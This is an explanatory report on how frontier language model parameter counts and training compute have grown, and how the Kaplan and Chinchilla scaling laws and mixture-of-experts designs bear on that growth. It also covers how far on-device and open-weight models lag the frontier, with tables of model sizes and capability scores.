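# Frontier model size, efficiency gains and the lag of on-device AI

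## Model size, training compute and the claim about scale

Large language models are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. A frontier model, one of the most capable models publicly available at a given time, usually runs on specialized chips in a data center. An on-device model runs on a single consumer graphics card (GPU), a laptop or a phone. Since 2018, the largest models have grown by orders of magnitude. Researchers have also found ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so small models can now do things that once required a data center.

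People often summarize this history by saying that gains from scale consistently exceed gains from efficiency, so AI on consumer hardware trails the frontier by a roughly constant time. This summary combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few terms and one formula.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A parameter is one of the numbers a model learns, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. The parameters start out close to random. The training program feeds text to the model, compares each prediction with the text that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages whose 16.2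 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate of it. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence:

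training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, treats that omission as a fair simplification when the training texts are short.

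The word "active" is needed because of a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts has layers with many parallel blocks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them to process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts, so only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters are active for any one token. Newer models activate a much smaller share. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its V4 Pro model 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active.

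The research group Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts when it estimates training compute. This makes a large difference for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size. The usual estimate comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), whose details soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Patel and Wong put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them active at a time, and some 13 trillion training tokens. The two active experts have about 222 billion parameters in total, so the rule gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus a little for the parts that all tokens share. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give a figure eight times too high.

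### Memory, and why open-weight does not mean on-device

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, because the next token may need a different expert and the whole model has to be accessible. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters take about 3.6 terabytes. The top gaming card, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, has 32 gigabytes, so holding the parameters alone would take 113 cards. A card with much more memory is not about to arrive either. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, from December 2026, relays industry talk that the next generation will not come out before 2028.

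At 16 bits, one such card holds at most 16 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the model's intermediate results also take up memory. Quantization loosens this limit by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so the same model takes less memory. Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so a model that already fits on the card becomes more capable.

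Even with quantization, some models with few active parameters are too large for the gaming card. DeepSeek also offers a smaller model, V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters out of 284 billion. The full 284 billion take more than 140 gigabytes, even though DeepSeek already stores the experts at 4 bits per parameter. The active parameters alone would fit on the card even at 16 bits.

Both V4 models are open-weight, so anyone may download the parameters, but neither is an on-device model in the sense used here. People often treat the two terms as the same, which causes confusion about the lag. An open-weight model that matched the frontier but needed a rack of data-center GPUs would not improve what a laptop can run.

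### Scaling laws, and the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The belief in scale rests largely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data or training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It falls smoothly and predictably as size and data grow, though each doubling helps less than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues found such trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameter count cut the loss by about 5%.

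The form most often used today comes from a group at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The terms with N and D are the loss added by the finite size of the model and of its training data, respectively. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

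Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D for a dense model, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. Under their scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter, and other developers trained even larger models on about the same amount of text.

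Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their runs. A run judged partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so shorter training on less data looked less effective than it is. Kaplan and colleagues' models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the best balance between size and data seems to shift slightly as compute grows.

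DeepMind tested this with a new model, Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as its earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table compares the two models. The exam scores are measurements, but the loss figures are predictions from smaller models. They come from putting each model's size and data into the formula that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

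| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss, but its additional training data lowers the loss by considerably more. The total falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, but no model can remove 1.82 of it, and the removable part shrinks by about a seventh. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which muddies the comparison somewhat, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Still, the optimizer is unlikely to explain why a model a quarter the size scored more than seven points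 higher on MMLU.

The refit was needed because the published constants from one of the original paper's three methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Correcting this brings that method's estimate to about 20 as well, which strengthens the case for equal scaling.

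Under Kaplan's law, a bigger budget meant, above all, a bigger model. Under Chinchilla's law, Gopher's budget was right for a model of about 67 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model made sense only with over 200 times as much compute. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lists the move from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's among the reasons why the parameter counts of leading models fell for a while after GPT-4. "Scale" can therefore mean either parameters or training compute, and the two can move in different directions.

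The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also applies only to getting the lowest loss for a given training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. A developer who expects many users, or who wants the model to fit on a phone, does better to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more data than that ratio implies. This makes training more expensive than it had to be but makes every later use cheaper.

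### Where the claim comes from

The usual reference for the power of scale, computer scientist Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is older than any of these laws. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". His examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge, such as the structure of chess or facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Simpler methods that searched or learned with much more computation then outperformed theirs. Sutton argued that this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that cannot.

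Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" compares computation with hand-built knowledge. It never compares large models with small ones, though it is often cited for claims it doesn't make. Overtraining a small model and distilling one from a large teacher are both ways to use more computation, so both are consistent with the lesson. If the price of computation falls, it also falls for laptops.

The step from "computation wins" to "large models win" comes more from Kaplan and colleagues, who expected larger language models to keep performing better. Epoch AI makes a current version of this claim in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. It says of the drivers of AI progress that "the story is dominated by scale", and estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

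### Gap and lag

The part of the claim about consumer hardware concerns time, and it is easy to confuse a lag with a gap. A lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and an on-device or open-weight model first matching it. A gap is the difference in score between two models at the same date.

Measuring either over several years requires a scale with no upper limit, since models soon reach the top of any single test. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale, combining results from 41 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. The units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

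On this scale, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 142.7 and o3, released in April 2025, at 147.1. If the first laptop model to match o1 had come out on the same day as o3, the gap would have been 4.4 points and the lag four months. The lag that corresponds to a given gap depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models without such reasoning. A gap of 7 points is half a year at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. If the frontier speeds up and the lag stays the same, the gap widens, and small models will appear to fall behind in side-by-side comparisons.

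### Three statements

The claim about scale comes apart into three statements that evidence can test separately:

1. At any date, the largest models are ahead of the small ones.
2. Scale has contributed more to progress than efficiency has.
3. The lag of on-device models is roughly constant.

The lead of the largest models does not prove that scale produced most of their improvement, though people tend to treat it as proof. Large models benefit from better methods too. Suppose a frontier model has 100 times the training compute of a laptop model. Over a year, better methods make each operation six times as effective for both models. The frontier developer also doubles its training compute, while the laptop model's stays the same. The frontier model's effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by the effectiveness of each) grows 12-fold, with a factor of six from efficiency and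 only two from scale. Its lead over the laptop model still grows from 100-fold to 200-fold, because the better methods help both models equally and only the frontier model's training compute increased.

The sixfold figure is plausible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Compute grows fivefold a year, a similar rate, so the relative contributions of scale and efficiency remain very uncertain.

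In the same example, efficiency contributes more than scale whether or not the lag is constant. With the frontier gaining a factor of 12 a year, the lag grows from about 1.9 years to about 2.1 as the lead widens from 100-fold to 200-fold. If the maker of the laptop model also doubled its training compute every year, by overtraining, the lead would stay at 100-fold and the lag at about 1.9 years.

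All this assumes that better methods help small and large models equally, which is doubtful. Distillation mostly helps smaller models, because they learn from a larger one, and other methods may help only with a great deal of compute.

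## How parameter counts and training compute have grown

Training compute has risen steadily since 2020, with no clear break. Parameter counts rose sharply until 2023, fell for a year or two, and then rose again. Among released models whose size is public, the largest have less than twice as many parameters as GPT-4.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many, and GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion in March 2023, about ten times as many as GPT-3. Growth therefore slowed long before it reversed, from a factor of almost 40 a year before GPT-3 to about 2.3 a year after it. Erdil calculated that even the slower pace would have led to models with close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024.

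The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also smaller than it looks. GPT-3 was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for each token, while GPT-4, if the leak is right, used only a small share. Total parameters grew tenfold, but active parameters probably less than doubled.

### The smaller models of 2023 and 2024

By late 2024 the leading models were probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published parameter counts for their models, but Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

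Some of the evidence came from open-weight models. The best at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both outperformed the original GPT-4 across benchmarks despite being much smaller. To assess whether OpenAI and Anthropic had also moved to smaller models, Erdil looked at how fast they served their models and how much they charged.

A provider can run a large model fairly fast or fairly cheaply, but it is hard to do both. Chips have to read the parameters they use from memory to write each token, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware. Spreading the model over more chips speeds up each reply but costs more. Serving more users at once on the same chips lowers the cost per token but slows each reply.

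| Model | Output tokens per second, per user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leak) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimate) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimate) |

Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, costs $3. At GPT-4o's price, each GPU has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, to cover its cost, and more if OpenAI wants a profit. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to estimate the speeds and costs at which a provider could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down copies of it. The copy that best fit GPT-4o's speed and price was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, which gives the figure of 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor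 of two.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive. A provider with a very well optimized setup might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. But Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, and the model hardly slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens, so Erdil guessed that it was much smaller than GPT-4.

The method has a weakness that matters more now than it did then. Speed and price mostly reflect active parameters, and the scaled-down copies kept GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters, roughly one in eight. A sparser model could be just as fast with many more total parameters. At GPT-4's ratio, a model with 200 billion parameters has 25 billion active. If GPT-4o had that many active parameters but the same active share as DeepSeek V4 Pro (3%), it would have about 800 billion in total. The extra experts would take up memory, which also costs money,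 so 800 billion is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Still, the fall in active parameters is better established than the fall in total parameters.

### Why developers made their models smaller

The move from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's was one reason. Erdil gave three others:

- **Demand.** ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than the companies seem to have expected, and the cost of running the models became hard to ignore. This favored overtraining. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for instance, Meta raised the training compute and left the size alone. It also favored distillation, and Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both probably had larger teachers.
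- **Reasoning.** Human reading speed used to be fast enough. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token that the user sees, it has to be much faster.
- **Synthetic data.** A developer can have models generate training text, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo generated the games it learned from. More compute then goes into each training token, and total training compute can rise without a larger model.

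If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did have larger teacher models, the largest models were bigger than any on sale, so a record of released models understates their size.

Erdil did not expect frontier models to keep shrinking. Developers could switch to Chinchilla's scaling law only once, and demand would probably not jump again as it had in 2023. Better hardware would make large models cheaper to run. Large models also benefit more from reasoning at length, since a small model may lose coherence over a long text or miss complicated patterns.

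The expectation about demand has not held up well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put annual growth at about tenfold for token demand and three- to fourfold for supply. A company facing that gap still has a strong reason to keep the models it sells small.

### Growth since 2025

Parameter counts rose again anyway. The first large publicly known increase came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Musk said in November 2025 that both are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

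Thompson (2026), who maintains a large table of model sizes, had already estimated 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and treats the match as a check on the estimates. The check is fairly weak. The two models share a base, so they count as only one correct estimate. Thompson also uses private information from several labs, so the match doesn't show how well an outsider could estimate model sizes from prices and benchmarks alone.

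xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), but it is still not out. In April Musk said that the company was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. Meanwhile, the models that xAI ran for its users got smaller. IANS reported in *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) that the Grok on Musk's social network X was running on a model with 0.5 trillion parameters in June 2026, and that its successor, Grok 4.5, has a base of 1.5 trillion, half the size of Grok 3.

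Growth is clearest in open-weight models from China, whose developers publish parameter counts. DeepSeek used the same 685-billion-parameter design for every model from V3 until V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (The Decoder, *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*). Moonshot AI went from 1 trillion parameters in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) to 2.8 trillion a year later in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, about seven times as many as the Qwen3.5 model from six months before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion, according to *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026). In Europe, Mistral trained a model with 1 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion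 parameter text output model*).

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| GPT-4 (leak) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | over 222 billion | 13 trillion |
| GPT-4o (estimate) | May 2024 | 200 billion | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (estimate) | 2024 | 400 billion | – | – |
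| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | – |
| Grok 5 | unreleased | 6 trillion (planned) | – | – |

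Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with more parameters than GPT-4, as scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It came out more than three years after GPT-4.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and the indirect evidence is too thin for outsiders to estimate them with much confidence. According to scaling01, Michael Truell, the head of the coding company Cursor, said that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. scaling01 takes Truell to mean Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, puts GPT-5.5 closer to 3 trillion, and mentions a rumor of 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size based on its factual knowledge range from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion.

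### How Erdil's forecasts have done

In December 2024, Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly did. For the other models there are only estimates, and they disagree. Thompson puts GPT-5 at 3 trillion parameters, well above GPT-4, while Truell's remark suggests that some leading models were still slightly smaller than GPT-4 a year later. A poster on the forum LessWrong guesses that Opus 4.8 is based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0. If so, Anthropic's models of early 2025 would also have been slightly smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4's size comes from a leak too, so 1.5 trillion and 1.8 trillion are close to a tie. The forecast can't be scored yet, but 80% looks a little high. Erdil's looser prediction, that sizes would return to about GPT-4's level or slightly above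 it, looks right.

The other forecast was a roughly 60% chance that frontier models would grow by less than a factor of 10 over the following three years, a period that ends around the first half of 2028. Starting from Grok 3, a tenfold increase would mean 30 trillion parameters. No released model of known size is larger than Grok 3, and xAI's planned 10-trillion-parameter model would be only 3.3 times as large. The forecast is on track, with more than a year to go.

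The LessWrong post predicts that the largest models will grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to perhaps 240 trillion in 2028, based on the memory and bandwidth of coming servers, the compute available for training, and scaling laws. Erdil estimated that a provider using 2024 hardware could have served a 100-trillion-parameter model for about $3,000 per million output tokens, which begins to approach the cost of hiring a person for the same work. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. The LessWrong post discusses a price of $70 per million output tokens for the 240-trillion-parameter model, so most of the disagreement is about how quickly servers with far more fast memory will arrive.

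### Growth rates depend on the starting point

Because the parameter record rises, falls and rises again, it supports almost any growth rate. Here is the growth up to Kimi K3, measured from five different models:

| Starting model | Kimi K3's size relative to it | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 24,000 times | 250% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 16 times | 57% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.6 times | 14% |
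| GPT-4o (2024) | 14 times | 240% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0.93 times | −5% |

Model size can appear to be growing rapidly if the comparison starts from GPT-4o, or to have stopped growing if it starts from GPT-4 or Grok 3. The figure for GPT-4o is also uncertain by a factor of two because the model's size is.

The research firm Omdia's estimate is near the low end, with frontier models gaining only about 5% a year in parameters since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, the Cyprus Mail reported. This rate makes more sense if the series starts with the very large research models of 2021. Google's Switch Transformer, a sparse mixture of experts, already had 1.6 trillion parameters that year, and 5% annual growth from there gives about 2 trillion in 2026. The series can't start at GPT-3's size, since 175 billion parameters growing at 5% a year would still be under 230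 billion in 2026.

Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to AI agents, which get part of their performance from using tools, replacing expensive computation on GPUs with cheap computation on CPUs. Agents may contribute to the slowdown now, but they came into wide use too late to explain why it began in 2021. Omdia also found that "small" used to mean models of around 100 million parameters and increasingly means 7 to 14 billion. Small models have therefore grown about 100-fold while frontier models supposedly stopped growing.

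Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters for each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020. It has 896 experts but uses only 16 at a time. Moonshot AI says its new architecture, including this sparser design, makes scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. Adding parameters that are mostly inactive is therefore partly a way to improve efficiency, because it increases capability for the same number of operations.

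But the idle parameters still take up memory. Even at about 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters fill some 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 44 top gaming graphics cards, so this efficiency gain doesn't help the model fit on a laptop.

### The record of training compute

Training compute has grown much more steadily. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of fourfold to fivefold a year for all notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. The figure since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year.

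Three models provide a rough check on how fast training compute has grown. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, GPT-3 used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Compute therefore grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.3-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The average growth rate did not fall in the second period, even though it includes the smaller models of 2023 and 2024.

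Over the same years, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. That is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. The extra money has gone mostly into larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips has probably been the biggest driver of compute growth since 2018, with longer training runs and better chips also contributing.

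This split matters for consumer hardware because someone who replaces a laptop every few years at the same price can benefit from cheaper computation, but their spending does not grow.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Few developers report their training compute, so Epoch AI, which compiled the dataset behind these trends, estimates the missing figures. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how. Epoch's researchers prefer to calculate the number of operations from a model's architecture and training data. If they can't, they use the hardware and the length of the training run, or what the run cost. If none of this is public, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

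Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistral Large 4's compute is harder to estimate because Franzen gives its active parameters but no token count. The estimate has to start from the hardware, 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs running for roughly two months. Outsiders rarely know the average speed GPUs sustain during training. If each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they averaged half that speed because they spent more time waiting for data and for one another, it used about 1 × 10²⁵.

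Epoch AI attaches a confidence level to each entry. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 31 is more than two years of growth, so speculative estimates are of little use for judging which of two closed models used more compute. A trend over many models is more reliable because independent errors partly cancel out, though errors from a shared assumption do not.

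Compute data is also incomplete. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Data on frontier models has since become scarcer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. If the trend has held since Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 use around ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did, or about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No public figure confirms this extrapolation.

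### Where the compute went

Training compute kept growing even though models did not, mostly because developers used more training data. According to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 0.28 times as many active parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on at least 107 times as many tokens, so its initial training took about 30 times as much compute. The increase came entirely from more data and was partly offset by the smaller number of active parameters.

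That run came to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4's and about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The models are much closer in size, with 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro and 3 trillion for Grok 4. The 2% figure understates V4 Pro's share because the Grok 4 estimate covers all training, while the V4 Pro figure covers only the first stage. Even so, total parameters are a poor guide to training compute.

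Training data and compute have grown for small models too. Thompson lists LFM2.5-350M, a 2026 model with 350 million parameters, at 80,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. That ratio implies 28 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Training it would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly a fifth of GPT-3's compute, though GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters.

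Reinforcement learning took up another part of the training compute. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This uses a lot of compute but adds no parameters. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, and xAI presented Grok 4 as an upgrade to Grok 3's base through reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for different domains, partly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model.

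The compute used to generate synthetic data is the hardest to count. Epoch AI's figures cover a model's initial training and its later fine-tuning. If another model ran for weeks to generate the training text, that compute may not appear in the total, and the published trend would then understate how much compute went into recent models.

### Spending on compute

Data center capacity offers a partial check on the trend in training compute, because it doesn't depend on guesses about particular models. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That is growth of around fourfold a year, in line with the trend in training compute. However, these chips also run experiments and serve users, and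 the share OpenAI devotes to each use could change from year to year.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic started from much less, but its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same source reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

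Anthropic has agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, where xAI is training its own largest models. At the end of 2025, xAI had less than half of OpenAI's compute, even though it had disclosed the largest model and, as far as outsiders know, had done the largest training run.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips, probably 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes that they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could not grow faster than the supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would require worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1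 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending slowed, compute would still grow for a while, because companies would keep adding chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

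## Large and small models released at the same time

AI companies usually sell several sizes of model at once. Two models that one company releases in the same month share much of their training data and methods, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether the largest models lead at any given date.

### Size tiers from one developer

Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI released four model families with three tiers each. The table gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 90% confidence intervals, from data that Epoch AI accessed in September 2026.

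| Family | Smallest tier | Middle tier | Largest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 130.9 (126.3–133.1) | 135.8 (132.1–137.5) | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 141.1 (136.9–143.0) | 145.9 (144.1–147.5) | 150.0 (fixed by definition) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 146.3 (144.2–148.0) | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 156.2 (153.8–158.6) | 158.9 (156.4–161.4) | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |

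In all four families, the larger tier scored higher every time. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because a company has little reason to sell an expensive tier that does worse than its cheap one. A disappointing large model may never go on sale, and would then be missing from the table.

New small tiers scored close to larger ones from earlier families. GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini, which was released seven months earlier. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.7 points below the full GPT-5, a gap small enough that the two may be equal. Luna, the smallest tier of GPT-5.6, roughly matched the full GPT-5.4 four months after the latter's release.

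Google and Anthropic have had smaller gaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 154.4 (152.8–156.4), compared with 154.6 (152.5–157.1) for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4 both score 143.0, with intervals of 140.0–144.5 and 140.9–144.5. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, the two Gemini models scored 156.3 and 156.6.

In both pairs, though, the small model is newer, by three months for Gemini and five for Claude. At its recent pace, the frontier rises 3.5 points in three months, so a small model that ties with an older large one is usually behind large models released around the same time. Haiku 4.5 was 3.9 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-size model released two weeks earlier.

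When a large and a small model are released on the same day, the larger one usually scores higher, but sometimes the difference is too small to measure. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.8 and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 135.6. That May, Claude Sonnet 4 came within a point of Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small, which scored 148.7 and 150.2. All these differences are well within the margin of error.

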